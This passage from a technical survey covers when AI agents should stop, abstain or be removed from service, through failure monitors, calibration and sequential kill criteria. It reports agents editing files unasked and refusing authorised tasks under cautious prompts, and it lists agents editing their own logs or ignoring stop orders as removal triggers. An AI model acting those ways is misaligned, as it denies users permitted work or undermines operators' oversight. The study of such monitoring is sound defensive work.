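An agent may also need to stop because it cannot finish within its remaining budget. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *BAGEN* whether agents can recognise this. They recorded five models working on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and the management of a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run to the same model turn by turn, with a summary of the resources used so far. At every turn, the model had to estimate a range for the resources still needed or declare the task impossible. "Impossible" was the right answer if the recorded run did not succeed within the budget, even if another attempt might have.

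All five models gave persistently optimistic estimates. In every combination of model and environment, they underestimated how much more of the budget a run would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still classed the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their assessments changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

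Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones, which Lin and colleagues interpret as overconfidence rather than a reaction to difficult tasks. Task success again correlated only weakly with the quality of the estimates (about 0.35).

Some of this optimism is easy to train away. After a small model learned from worked examples of the puzzle, its accuracy at telling feasible cases from impossible ones rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Reinforcement learning without those examples failed, and one resulting model declared every case impossible. The skill also transferred poorly. Models kept only 17% to 36% of their reward when moved to a different environment.

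Even an optimistic agent's estimates can be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending a run the first time the agent called it impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are larger than the agents' late change of judgement might suggest, partly because one pessimistic answer ends a run, even if most answers at that stage are optimistic.

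False stops are a concern when a single "impossible" estimate ends a run. On successful runs, 6.6% of GPT-5.2's estimates were wrongly "impossible". If these errors were independent, a run that would have succeeded after ten estimates would have about a 50% chance of being cut short. The measured loss of successful runs was far smaller, so the errors must cluster in a few runs.

Whether the rule is worth using depends on the value of a finished task. Suppose 40 out of 100 runs fail, every run costs 1 dollar, and the rule saves half of the tokens on failed runs but loses three successes. The rule saves 20 dollars in tokens, but if a finished task is worth 50 dollars, it loses 150 dollars in finished tasks. It suits agents whose runs are expensive compared with the value of what they produce, or agents that can retry cheaply.

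These savings come from replayed runs. In service, the agent would have to use tokens to make the estimates, and asking for them could change how it works.

### What an agent should do when it stops

*Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026), as Liu and colleagues describe it, adapts existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering so that some tasks are impossible, for example because the request rests on a false premise or the item the user wants doesn't exist. It measures whether agents stop and how quickly. AgentAbstain, by contrast, gives the same credit to an agent that asks at once and one that asks after twenty pointless searches, provided neither has taken the critical action.

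Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian are more concerned with what a good stop consists of. Their "informed abstention" blocks the next tool call, names the condition that is not met, and leads to a specific remedy. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

- The call lacks necessary information, such as which lamp to refund. The agent asks for exactly that.
- The agent cannot confirm something it relies on, such as whether an earlier payment went through. It makes one limited check, then continues or hands over.
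- Nobody has authorised this particular action. The agent states what it is about to do and waits for approval.

Informed abstention is therefore usually a pause, and becomes a stop only if the agent hands the task over.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this in 144 simulated scenarios in personnel administration and server management. In 120 hazardous scenarios the agent should not proceed, and in the other 24 the user had explicitly authorised the action. They compared agents with no special instruction, agents with a cautious instruction in the prompt, and agents whose harness checked each call. The first figure in each cell below is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent or the harness stopped, and the second is the share of authorised tasks completed.

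| Model | No instruction | Cautious prompt | Harness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With the cautious prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks. It treated the instruction as overriding the user's consent, so no confirmation was enough. The same prompt improved Gemini 2.5 Pro on both measures, so operators need to test a cautious instruction on the model that will receive it.

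With only 24 authorised scenarios, each one moves a score by 4 percentage points, so the harness check's lead is less certain than it seems. The check can also only block calls, which cannot make an agent more willing to act. Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 29% to 79% must therefore have another cause, perhaps the wording of the prompt, which differed between arrangements.

No model scored above 91% on the hazardous scenarios. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the shortfall to agents that declined without requesting a tool, so the harness had nothing to block. Such a run may be harmless, but the harness has no record of why the agent stopped.

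In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 software problems that somebody had already fixed. Five models proposed unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling the agents to reproduce the problem first reduced unnecessary changes, but they then wrongly left the code alone when a problem was only partly fixed.

### Newer models and real use

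Newer models still sometimes act when nobody has asked them to. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model continue it in the role of the user. In one test, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one run, the simulated user asked whether a change was feasible, and DeepSeek V4 Pro made the change.

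These counts may exaggerate the problem. A person checked ten of the judge model's verdicts, and the results suggest that only about 55% of flagged sessions were real violations by that person's standard. The person and the model disagreed about edits to comments and documents, which technically broke the test's rules but did not affect how the program worked. Across all of Lim and Neo's tests, the models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale of overreach from 1 to 10.

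Data from real use suggest that agents stop to ask questions fairly often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. According to a summary by CFA UK, Claude Code stops for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupt it. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports from the same research that the agent asks about twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones.

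Both comparisons count the agent's questions, but they do not measure whether it needed to ask or how often it carried on when it should have asked. An agent that asked at random, but more often on long tasks, could produce similar figures.

### The price of too much caution

AgentAbstain contains equal numbers of tasks that call for action and for abstention, but in most jobs, tasks that call for abstention are probably much rarer. If 50 of every 1,000 requests called for abstention, and every failure to act on the other 950 counted as a false stop, Gemini 3.1 Pro would make about 90 false stops and 17 missed stops at its AgentAbstain rates. Claude Opus 4.7 would make about 223 false stops and 10 or 11 missed stops.

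The more cautious model therefore makes 133 extra false stops to avoid about 7 missed ones. That is worthwhile only if a missed stop is at least roughly 20 times as harmful as a false one. If half of the requests called for abstention, the two models would be equally good when both errors were equally harmful. One model can therefore be much more useful to a particular operator than another with almost the same score.

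An agent that asks about every harmless step may also weaken human oversight, because people may start approving its requests without reading them. According to the summary posted by CFA UK, new users of Claude Code approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% as they gain experience. The figures do not show that frequent questions cause this, and experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. But when nobody reviews individual actions, more depends on the agent stopping at the right moments.

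### Which decisions to leave to the agent

An operator can usually accept an agent's decision to stop, because an unnecessary stop normally wastes only some of a person's time. The operator has much less reason to trust its decision to continue. In AgentAbstain, about four in ten runs that called for abstention ended without a clear refusal or question, and the models were no more careful when an action would change something.

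The agent can reasonably be left to decide when to ask about an ambiguous request, report that it lacks a tool, or give up on work that it can safely leave unfinished. The harness should still limit turns and spending, since the agent may overestimate its chances of success and give up too late. If false stops become a problem, the operator can require the agent to name the missing fact or permission before it hands over, and can review a sample of those reasons.

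The harness should run a check before an irreversible action, whether or not the agent has noticed a problem. For the travel agent, the harness could refuse to cancel a flight until it has confirmed a seat on the replacement flight. Better still, a single tool could exchange the bookings, so that a failed rebooking leaves the original flight in place. Code should also handle conflicts between records where it can compare them, because agents are particularly poor at this. An outside monitor can cover some of the cases that fixed checks miss. None of these tests shows whether an agent would obey someone else's order to halt.

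An operator can measure both kinds of error by pairing the agent's past tasks with altered versions in which it should stop. For the refund agent, the operator might remove an order number, add a second lamp or make the courier's record contradict the customer's email. Running the pairs on a copy of the system prevents real payments. Repeating them after every change of model would show whether an upgrade had made the agent worse at stopping. With 100 pairs, each error rate is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points, so the test would detect a large decline but could miss a small one.

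## Stopping runs that a monitor predicts will fail

An agent that overestimates its chances rarely gives up in time, and a fixed budget stops a failing run only once the budget is used up. A monitor, a separate program that watches the run, can stop it sooner if it has learned from past runs to recognize signs of failure. In 2026, several research groups published monitors for agents that repair software, play text games, shop in a simulated store or operate ordinary computer programs. These monitors can reduce the resources wasted on failing runs, but they also stop some runs that would have succeeded, and the rate of these false stops is harder to control than it first appears.

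### How a failure monitor works

Most of these monitors follow the same procedure.

1. Collect finished runs and label each one a success or a failure. For a coding agent, the label depends on whether the final code passes a set of hidden tests.
2. Cut each run into partial runs, such as the last few steps before some point, and give every piece the label of the whole run.
3. Train a scorer to estimate from such a piece how likely the run is to fail.
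4. Score some successful runs that were not in the training data, and set a threshold that few of them cross.
5. In service, score each run at intervals and end it the first time its score reaches the threshold.

The labels in step 2 are crude because each records only how one continuation turned out, and the first steps of a failed run may be sound. With thousands of runs, the scorer can still learn patterns that tend to come before failure.

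The threshold is hard to set because a good run has to pass every check. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of stopping a run that would have succeeded. If these errors are independent, the chance of passing 30 checks is $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, so the monitor stops 26% of the good runs. The loss could be as low as 1% if every check flagged the same runs, or as high as 30% if every check flagged different ones. An operator therefore can't work out how many good runs the monitor will stop from the error rate per check alone.

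The remedy is to calibrate on whole runs. The operator records each successful run's highest score at any check, since a single score that is too high ends a run. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses 90 successful runs and aims to stop at most 5% of them, which is four, so it sets the threshold just above the fifth-highest maximum. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) also uses each run's maximum, and proves that with enough calibration runs this limits false stops however long a run lasts. The proof assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

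### StopLoss and its rivals

StopLoss is named after the order to sell a share once its price falls to a set level. Its monitor consists of five copies of a small language model, each fine-tuned separately on 61,315 pieces of runs from 4,867 coding tasks. At step 5 and every third step after that, each copy receives the step count and the agent's last three actions with their results. The copies write no reasoning, and the monitor averages the probabilities they assign to the answer "abort".

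Liang and colleagues replayed recorded runs of two agents, one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the other on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents had tried to fix real faults in open-source software, taken from SWE-bench Verified and three projects in SWE-bench Pro. The researchers also asked larger general-purpose models to judge the same excerpts. The table compares StopLoss with the judge that ranked failures best in each setting.

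| Benchmark and agent | Monitor | Ranking | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Monitoring cost | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Luna | StopLoss | 0.622 | 5.0% | 1.0% | $0.44 | −4.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.633 | 20.2% | 8.2% | $33.20 | +116.8% |
| Verified, Sonnet | StopLoss | 0.561 | 0% | 0% | $0.44 | +0.2% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.747 | 32.3% | 4.3% | $127.13 | +34.7% |
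| Pro, Luna | StopLoss | 0.614 | 43.5% | 27.8% | $0.20 | −24.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.657 | 29.0% | 13.2% | $15.36 | +59.3% |
| Pro, Sonnet | StopLoss | 0.579 | 19.8% | 8.4% | $0.30 | −30.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.695 | 31.1% | 4.7% | $34.59 | −26.5% |

The ranking figure is the chance that a piece of a failing run gets a higher score than a piece of a successful run that has cost about the same so far. Guessing would give 0.5, so StopLoss ranks failures only modestly better than chance. But one check costs only about $0.00024, and the judges cost between 8 and 326 times as much.

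The counts behind the percentages are small. In the first row, StopLoss stopped nine of 425 runs, and six of those nine would have failed. In the "Pro, Luna" setting, it stopped 70 of 213 runs, and 40 of those 70 would have succeeded. Liang and colleagues also found that, across all of Luna's runs on SWE-bench Verified, three stops accounted for about two thirds of the cost that correct stops avoided.

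Two examples show how a run's appearance can mislead. In one, the agent kept trying to recover a broken terminal, and the run scored 0.955, above the threshold of 0.876, although its final code passed the tests. In the other, the agent's own tests passed and it seemed ready to finish, but the run failed without ever scoring above 0.550.

### When stopping early pays

Let $C$ be the cost of running every task to the end and $S$ the number of tasks solved. Suppose a monitor avoids a fraction $g$ of that cost, costs $mC$ itself and stops a fraction $r$ of the runs that would have succeeded. The operator then spends $C(1 - g + m)$ and gets $S(1 - r)$ solved tasks, so the cost per solved task changes by the factor

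$$\frac{1 - g + m}{1 - r}, \qquad \text{which is below 1 exactly when} \qquad g > m + r.$$

The savings have to cover both the monitoring bill and the lost successes.

Claude Opus 5 ranked failures better than any other monitor in the study, but using it to stop Sonnet's runs on SWE-bench Verified made each solved task more expensive. Stopping runs early avoided 16.0% of the execution cost, but the monitor's checks added 44.9%, and it stopped 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. The cost per solved task was therefore multiplied by $(1 - 0.16 + 0.449)/(1 - 0.043)$, or about 1.35. If the checks had been free, the cost per solved task would have fallen by about 12%. On SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more, the same monitor saved money.

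The condition $g > m + r$ values a solved task at what it costs to produce. That suits an operator with a fixed budget and an endless supply of similar tasks, who can spend the savings on more of them. If a solved task is worth $k$ times its cost, the condition becomes

$$g > m + kr.$$

This matters a great deal when agents are cheap to run. The 425 runs in the first row of the table cost a total of $28.44. StopLoss saved about $1.50 of that but lost three solved tasks, so an operator who valued each solved task at more than about 50 cents would have done better without it. For Luna on SWE-bench Pro, the monitor stops being worthwhile once a solved task is worth about 1.6 times its cost. Operators lose less if they can rerun stopped tasks.

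### Why one threshold gave two very different false-stop rates

StopLoss used the same threshold for all of Luna's runs and ranked failures almost equally well on both benchmarks (0.622 and 0.614). But it stopped 1.0% of the successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro, against a target of 5%.

A ranking measure depends only on the order of the scores. If every run on a new benchmark scored 0.1 higher, the measure would not change, but many more runs would cross the threshold. Liang and colleagues suggest that successful runs scored differently on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and that longer runs gave the monitor more chances to stop them. The median successful run lasted 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified.

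A shift in the scores probably explains most of the difference. Length can hardly be the main reason, even though some runs are much longer than the median. A run of 13 steps has checks at steps 5, 8 and 11, and a run of 16 steps has one more. If three checks lose 1.0% of good runs, a fourth at the same rate brings the loss to about 1.3%.

Calibration works better when the calibration runs resemble the later ones. For example, *CURA* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents that operate ordinary computer programs, repeatedly split 290 successful runs at random into sets for fitting, calibration and testing. With false-alarm limits of 5%, 10% and 20%, the monitor flagged 1.9%, 5.6% and 14.0% of the unseen successful runs and caught 24%, 41% and 56% of the failures.

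An operator should therefore set the threshold using successful runs of the work the agent will do, and set it again when the work or the agent's model changes. As with any stop rule, the operator also has to let a random sample of flagged runs continue to the end. Otherwise, the logs will look the same whether the false-stop rate is 28% or 1%.

### Spreading the false stops over several rounds

Early stops save the most, but there is little evidence to base them on. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, looked for evidence in the activations of the agent's language model, which are long lists of numbers it computes as it produces text. After each of the first six rounds of a run, a simple statistical model called a probe uses the activations from one layer to predict whether the run will fail.

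In the best case, the probe's ranking score was already 0.86 after the first round. A scorer that used only outward signs, such as the number of tokens and error messages, was barely better than chance at that point. It became useful around the third or fourth round, but by then over a third of the runs had ended.

Ruan and colleagues set a target for recall, the share of otherwise successful runs that pass all six checks. A 90% target allows the checks to stop 10% of those runs by mistake, and they had to choose how to divide these false stops among the rounds. A strict check in round 1 saves most of a run's work but may be little better than a guess, while a check in round 6 can use more information but has less work left to save. They simulated all 46,656 combinations of six strictness levels across the six rounds, using a separate set of runs. From the combinations that kept recall at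 least two percentage points above the target, they chose the one that saved the most work.

These are the shares of generated tokens saved at a 90% target, for the two best cases and the weakest:

| Environment and model | Same strictness in every round | One check only | Searched combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.3% | 40.1% | 60.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 8.3% | 54.9% |
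| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 2.8% | 24.7% |

At a 95% target, the best case still saved 45.0%. By the break-even formula, a saving of 60.2% with 10% false stops would reduce the cost per success by about 56% if the monitor were free. But Ruan and colleagues didn't measure money or running time, and they simulated the stops on recorded runs. The models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. TextCraft is a text game about crafting objects, WebShop is a simulated online shop, and no run lasted more than 20 rounds. The same signal might not appear so early when a large model works on a software bug.

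The recall figures are averages over 20 random splits of the runs. In one test of the safety margin, recall fell below the target in up to 4 of the 20 splits with the margin and in up to 12 without it.

A monitor with little calibration data should stop very few runs, and this one mostly did. In ALFWorld, a harder simulated household, the weakest agent produced few successes to calibrate on, and the monitor saved only 2% to 4% of tokens. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tests a different safeguard, which ends a run only when the predictor's confidence in success or failure reaches a threshold. With a 90% threshold, it saved 20% and 16% of steps on two benchmarks, and the predictions were correct for about 84% and 90% of the runs it ended. On a third benchmark, the predictions were near chance at every threshold, yet the 80% threshold still ended a quarter of the runs. A confidence threshold is therefore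 weak protection when the predictions are little better than chance.

### How many successful runs a guarantee needs

A search through 46,656 combinations is likely to find some that look safe by luck. Ruan and colleagues therefore offer an optional certificate, for which the operator freezes the chosen monitor and tests it once on new runs not used in the search. The operator deploys the monitor only if the test supports the promised recall.

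The arithmetic is the same as for a log without any ruin. If the monitor lets all $n$ successful runs in the test continue, the operator can claim at least 99% recall with 95% confidence when

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

A 99% guarantee requires 299 successful runs, a 98% guarantee requires 149, and a 90% guarantee requires 29. A better scorer cannot reduce these numbers, because they already assume that the monitor makes no false stops in the test. With one false stop, a 99% guarantee requires 473 runs.

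Only successful runs count towards the minimum of 299. In ALFWorld, the weakest agent succeeded in 106 of 477 attempts, so it would need about 1,350 attempts to reach that minimum. Sadhuka and colleagues arrive at the same minimum for their method. If there are too few successful runs, their procedure sets the threshold to infinity and never stops a run.

Training the monitor also takes runs. Ruan and colleagues collected 800 for each combination of model and environment. If a monitor saves 40% of an average run, it needs 2,000 runs in service to offset 800 training runs, not counting the resources used for monitoring and the certificate. A change in the agent's work can invalidate both the threshold and the certificate before then.

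### Restarting after a stop

Stopping a run saves money but leaves the task undone. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor, FailFast, with a second attempt by the same agent.

FailFast is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It receives the description of the fault and the agent's last eight steps, and it ends a run only after several warnings. Wang and colleagues trained it on each run's final outcome and on a measure of progress, which they obtained by replaying the run and testing the unfinished code along the way. With a target of 5% false stops, FailFast saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens across four agents.

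The saving was 20.4% for the agent built on Qwen3.6-27B. A rule that only counted steps saved 11.4% at the same target, so more than half of the saving was possible without reading anything the agent did. Wang and colleagues also fitted the thresholds to the test tasks. A cross-check within those tasks gave nearly the same results, but it cannot show whether the thresholds would hold on other work, where StopLoss had trouble.

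The restart experiments allowed more false stops, with a target of 25%. FailFast ended 194 of the Qwen agent's 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. A new run then began with the original code and no memory of the stopped one. In one of the two versions, RestartSmart, the agent could inspect the stopped run's edits and choose whether to apply them.

| Second attempt | Would-be successes lost | Would-be failures solved | Tasks solved overall | Extra tokens |
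|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (no monitor) | – | – | 66.6% | – |
| From nothing | 22 of 80 | 23 of 114 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| With the old edits on offer | 7 of 80 | 33 of 114 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

Starting again from scratch gained one task out of 500, because the second attempts lost almost as many would-be successes as they gained from would-be failures. Offering the old edits to the second attempt brought the net gain to 26 tasks, mostly because a good run that the monitor had stopped by mistake could resume its own work. Each additional solved task took about as many tokens as eight ordinary runs, so this method solves more tasks but does not save money.

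For two other agents, the old edits raised the share of solved tasks by 3 to 4 percentage points. The advantage over starting from nothing was statistically significant for all three agents together, but not for either of these two alone.

The method relies on being able to reset the work. A code repository can be restored to its original state, but restarting a refund agent does not recover money it has already paid to a customer. The second attempt would need a record of that payment, even if everything else from the stopped run were left out.

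### What each monitor needs to see

Some monitors require access that is not always available. AgentStop, an earlier monitor that Wang and colleagues adapted for comparison, uses the probabilities that the agent's model assigns to its own words, and many companies do not reveal those probabilities.

| Monitor | What it needs from the run | Works with a closed model? | What makes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
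| StopLoss | Last three actions and results, step count | Yes | Five models of 7 billion parameters |
| FailFast | Task description, last eight steps | Yes | One model of 0.6 billion parameters |
| AgentStop | Word probabilities, token counts, repeated steps | Only if the provider reveals the probabilities | Decision trees |
| Probes | Activations inside the agent's model | No | A simple statistical formula |
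| GainCtrl | Task, past actions, feedback from the environment | Yes | Decision trees on an ordinary processor |

In experiments by Ruan and colleagues, access to activations improved early predictions. With a 95% recall target in TextCraft, the probes saved 42.2% of tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 24.8% for the scorer based on outward signs. Unlike StopLoss and FailFast, that scorer did not read the text of the run, so the comparison doesn't show that activations are better than text. Wang and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter version of FailFast caught no more failures than the 0.6-billion-parameter one, so a text monitor doesn't have to be large.

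Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GainCtrl*, change what the monitor predicts. Their agents may attempt a task up to 15 times and keep the best result. At each check, the monitor estimates how much the current attempt can still be expected to add to the best score so far, and it ends the attempt if the expected gain is too small. In symbols, the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Y - b,\, 0)\big],$$

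where $Y$ is the score the attempt would reach if it continued and $b$ is the best score already in hand. This is closer to the threshold rule of optimal stopping. A monitor that predicts only success or failure would class an attempt heading for 90% of the marks as a failure, even if nothing so far had scored above 50%. In three simulated environments, GainCtrl generally matched the quality of an adapted FailFast with fewer tokens. It needed a separately trained predictor for each agent and environment.

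### From task failure to harm

All of these monitors predict whether an agent will complete its task, not whether it will do damage. Most failed runs harm nobody, whereas the agent that freed space on the server by deleting the only copy of last year's invoices completed its task. Its run would enter the training data as a success, and a monitor trained on such runs learns to let them continue. Calibration makes this worse because it sets the threshold to let successful runs pass.

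To train a monitor to predict harmful runs, an operator would first need runs labelled for harm. A test suite can automatically label thousands of coding runs as passed or failed, but a person has to check for harm such as a missing folder, and most agents' logs contain few such cases. An operator can create more by running the agent on a copy of the server with planted hazards, although a monitor trained on these may miss other kinds of hazard.

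The threshold would also have to limit a different error, missed detections, because missing a deletion loses the operator's invoices, while missing an ordinary failure only wastes the remaining steps. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that their test can limit missed detections if the successful and unsuccessful runs swap roles. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of limit to mathematical solutions, using incorrect ones to set the threshold. The monitor stayed within the limit on missed errors, but strict limits caused many false alarms.

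The certificate then requires far more runs, because only harmful runs now count toward it. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 99% of harmful runs takes 299 harmful runs, even if the monitor catches every one. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, collecting that many takes about 300,000 ordinary runs.

No threshold can make up for a poor scorer. Schirmer and colleagues also tested monitors on conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model. The monitors caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations when the scorer was a general-purpose safety model. They caught nearly all of another set of harmful texts when the scorer had been trained for that kind of data. These experiments covered only text, so they do not show how well the monitors would recognise harmful actions by an agent with tools.

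Timing also matters more for a monitor meant to prevent harm, because it has to score each risky action before the harness carries it out. The simple threshold monitors in the mathematical test raised their correct alarms about halfway through a solution, which is early enough to save tokens. On the server, however, the agent could delete the folder at step 3. StopLoss makes its first check at step 5, FailFast cannot end a run before step 20, and RestartSmart is designed to let the agent finish its edits after the alarm.

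When harmful runs are rare, most alarms are false. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs while stopping 5% of the others, it stops about 55 harmless runs for each harmful one. Ending all of those runs is worthwhile only if a harmful run does at least 55 times as much damage as a false stop. The operator can reduce the damage from a false stop by having the alarm pause the run until a person has reviewed the proposed action. If each review takes two minutes, catching one harmful run takes a little under two hours of reviewing.

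## Deciding when to remove an agent from service

A monitor ends only one run, so an operator needs kill criteria to take an agent out of service. The online shop with the refund agent would have to decide which single events justify removal, what error rate it can tolerate, and how much evidence of a higher rate it needs before removing the agent.

### Why the criteria come before deployment

Suppose the refund agent pays three wrong amounts in its first month. The person who spent a year building it can find an excuse for each one, such as an odd order or a new mail system, while a colleague who never wanted the agent can call the same errors proof that it doesn't work. If the shop had agreed before launch how many errors in how many runs meant removal, the two of them would only need to count the errors and the runs.

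Choosing which period to examine after seeing the errors also creates a statistical problem. Errors cluster by chance, and a reviewer who chooses this way will usually pick a cluster. Nobody can then calculate how often the same procedure would remove a good agent.

The shop has to define an error precisely enough for two people to count the same ones. A customer may take two weeks to notice a wrong refund, so a run should count as a success only after that time has passed or staff have checked it. If staff can't check every run, they can check a random sample, and the shop then counts only those runs.

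The shop can change a criterion, but the new version should apply only to runs that start after the change. Otherwise somebody can relax the limit the day before the agent reaches it.

### One event or a rate

Some events justify taking the agent out of service the first time they happen:

- **Ruin**, such as deleting the only copy of the shop's payment records.
- **An action outside the agent's authority**, such as paying with an employee's password.
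- **Interference with control**, such as editing its own log or continuing after an order to stop.

For other errors, removal should depend on how often they occur, because every agent and every human clerk makes some of them. These errors include wrong amounts, forgotten emails, and requests for more than the customer is owed, as long as the harness blocks those requests before any money moves.

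A single event should suspend the agent at once, but somebody needs to find the cause before making the removal permanent. An employee may have used the agent's account, or the harness may have granted a permission by mistake. In the second case a replacement agent would have the same permission and could do the same damage.

### Wald's test for an error rate

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that can end after any observation, as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the shop accepts an error rate of 1% and considers 5% unacceptable. It wants at most about a 5% chance of removing an agent whose true rate is 1%, and the same chance of clearing one whose true rate is 5%.

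After $f$ failures and $s$ successes, the likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable those results are at a 5% error rate than at 1%:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.05}{0.01}\right)^{f} \left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{s}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running total. Each failure adds $\ln 5 = 1.609$, and each success subtracts $0.041$. The shop removes the agent when the total reaches $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944$ and clears it when the total falls to $-2.944$. Like the gambler's money, the total moves between two absorbing barriers.

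| Failures so far | Remove if successes number at most | Clear once successes reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 111 |
| 2 | 6 | 150 |
| 3 | 45 | 189 |
| 4 | 84 | 228 |

Two failures add up to 3.219, and six successes reduce that to 2.971, which is still above the limit. A seventh success would reduce it to 2.930, below the limit, so the agent would stay in service for the time being. It takes about 39 successes to offset one failure.

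Wald's limits are slightly approximate. Here the shop would remove an agent with a 1% failure rate about 3% of the time and clear one with a 5% failure rate about 5% of the time. The test takes about 110 runs on average for the 1% agent and 80 for the 5% agent. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same two error limits needs 181 runs, and the shop removes the agent if five or more fail.

The test guarantees little about agents whose true rate falls between the two rates. If the true rate is 2.5%, the shop removes the agent about 45% of the time. A shop that doesn't want to keep such an agent should lower the unacceptable rate and accept a longer test.

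By the same arithmetic, one event can be enough to conclude that something is wrong with an agent, whatever damage the event did. Suppose an acceptable agent would use someone else's password at most once in 100,000 runs, and the shop wants to catch any agent that does so once in 1,000 runs. One such event early in the test multiplies the likelihood ratio by 100, which takes it past the limit of 19.

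Wald's calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If a wrong price list causes two errors in one morning, the test counts them as separate evidence, so the shop will remove an agent with a 1% error rate more often than the 3% figure suggests if its errors come in bunches. The shop can group errors that share a known cause, provided it wrote the grouping rule before seeing them.

### Why informal looks remove good agents

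Suppose instead that the agent handles 20 requests a week, and a manager reads a weekly report and removes the agent if it made two or more errors that week. An agent with a 1% error rate has a 1.7% chance of making that many errors in a given week, but a 59% chance of doing so in at least one week of a year.

The shop can check Wald's total after every run without this problem. If the true error rate is 1%, the likelihood ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, starting at 1 and staying at 1 on average. The gambler can't reach 19 in more than one game out of 19, because those games alone would then raise the average above 1. The chance that the ratio ever reaches 19 is therefore at most about 5.3%, however long the agent runs and however often the shop checks.

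Informal reviews can also keep a bad agent in service. A manager who hopes the agent will succeed can always wait for another weekly report, and some reports will be good by chance.

### A test that restarts

Wald's test ends when the agent is cleared, but the agent keeps working. Its error rate can rise later, for example if the vendor changes the model or the shop starts selling abroad. If the shop kept adding to the old total, the agent's good record would hide the change. After 1,000 runs at a 1% error rate, the total would be about −25. If the rate then rose to 5%, the total would take about 670 more runs to reach the removal limit.

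A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + z_n),$$

where $z_n$ is 1.609 for a failure and −0.041 for a success. Each time the total returns to zero, the test in effect starts again. An agent can never build up credit that would excuse later errors.

A test that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so the shop chooses how often it can tolerate one. With the limit at 2.944, an agent with a 1% error rate triggers an alarm about once in 1,060 runs, or about once a year for this shop, which is no better than the manager's weekly rule. With the limit at 5, the average rises to about 11,000 runs, or more than ten years. But the higher limit also delays detection. If the error rate rises to 5%, the alarm comes after about 115 runs on average instead of 62.

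The manager could also reduce false alarms by waiting for three errors in one week. However, that rule would take about 265 runs to catch the 5% agent, because the error count resets every Monday.

### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Medical researchers faced the problem of repeated looks decades ago. Patients join a drug trial over months or years, and it would be wrong to keep giving them a treatment that the data already show to be harmful. But Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that repeated testing at the usual 5% level finds a difference between two identical treatments about 14% of the time with five tests and 19% with ten.

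Trials therefore use stopping boundaries, which require stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. With five looks, Pocock's boundary requires the difference between treatments to exceed 2.41 standard errors each time, rather than the 1.96 used for a single test. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last, so it stops a trial early only if the difference is very large.

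The international guideline ICH E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), tells researchers to set out the schedule of interim analyses before the first one. It also notes that stopping a trial for harm usually requires less evidence than stopping it for benefit, and it describes independent committees that review the data and can recommend stopping.

The shop can build the same asymmetry into Wald's test. If clearing a bad agent is the worse mistake, the shop can accept a 10% chance of removing a good one and only a 1% chance of clearing a bad one. The shop then removes an agent after two failures if it has had 22 or fewer successes, and an agent with no failures needs 110 successes to be cleared, up from 72.

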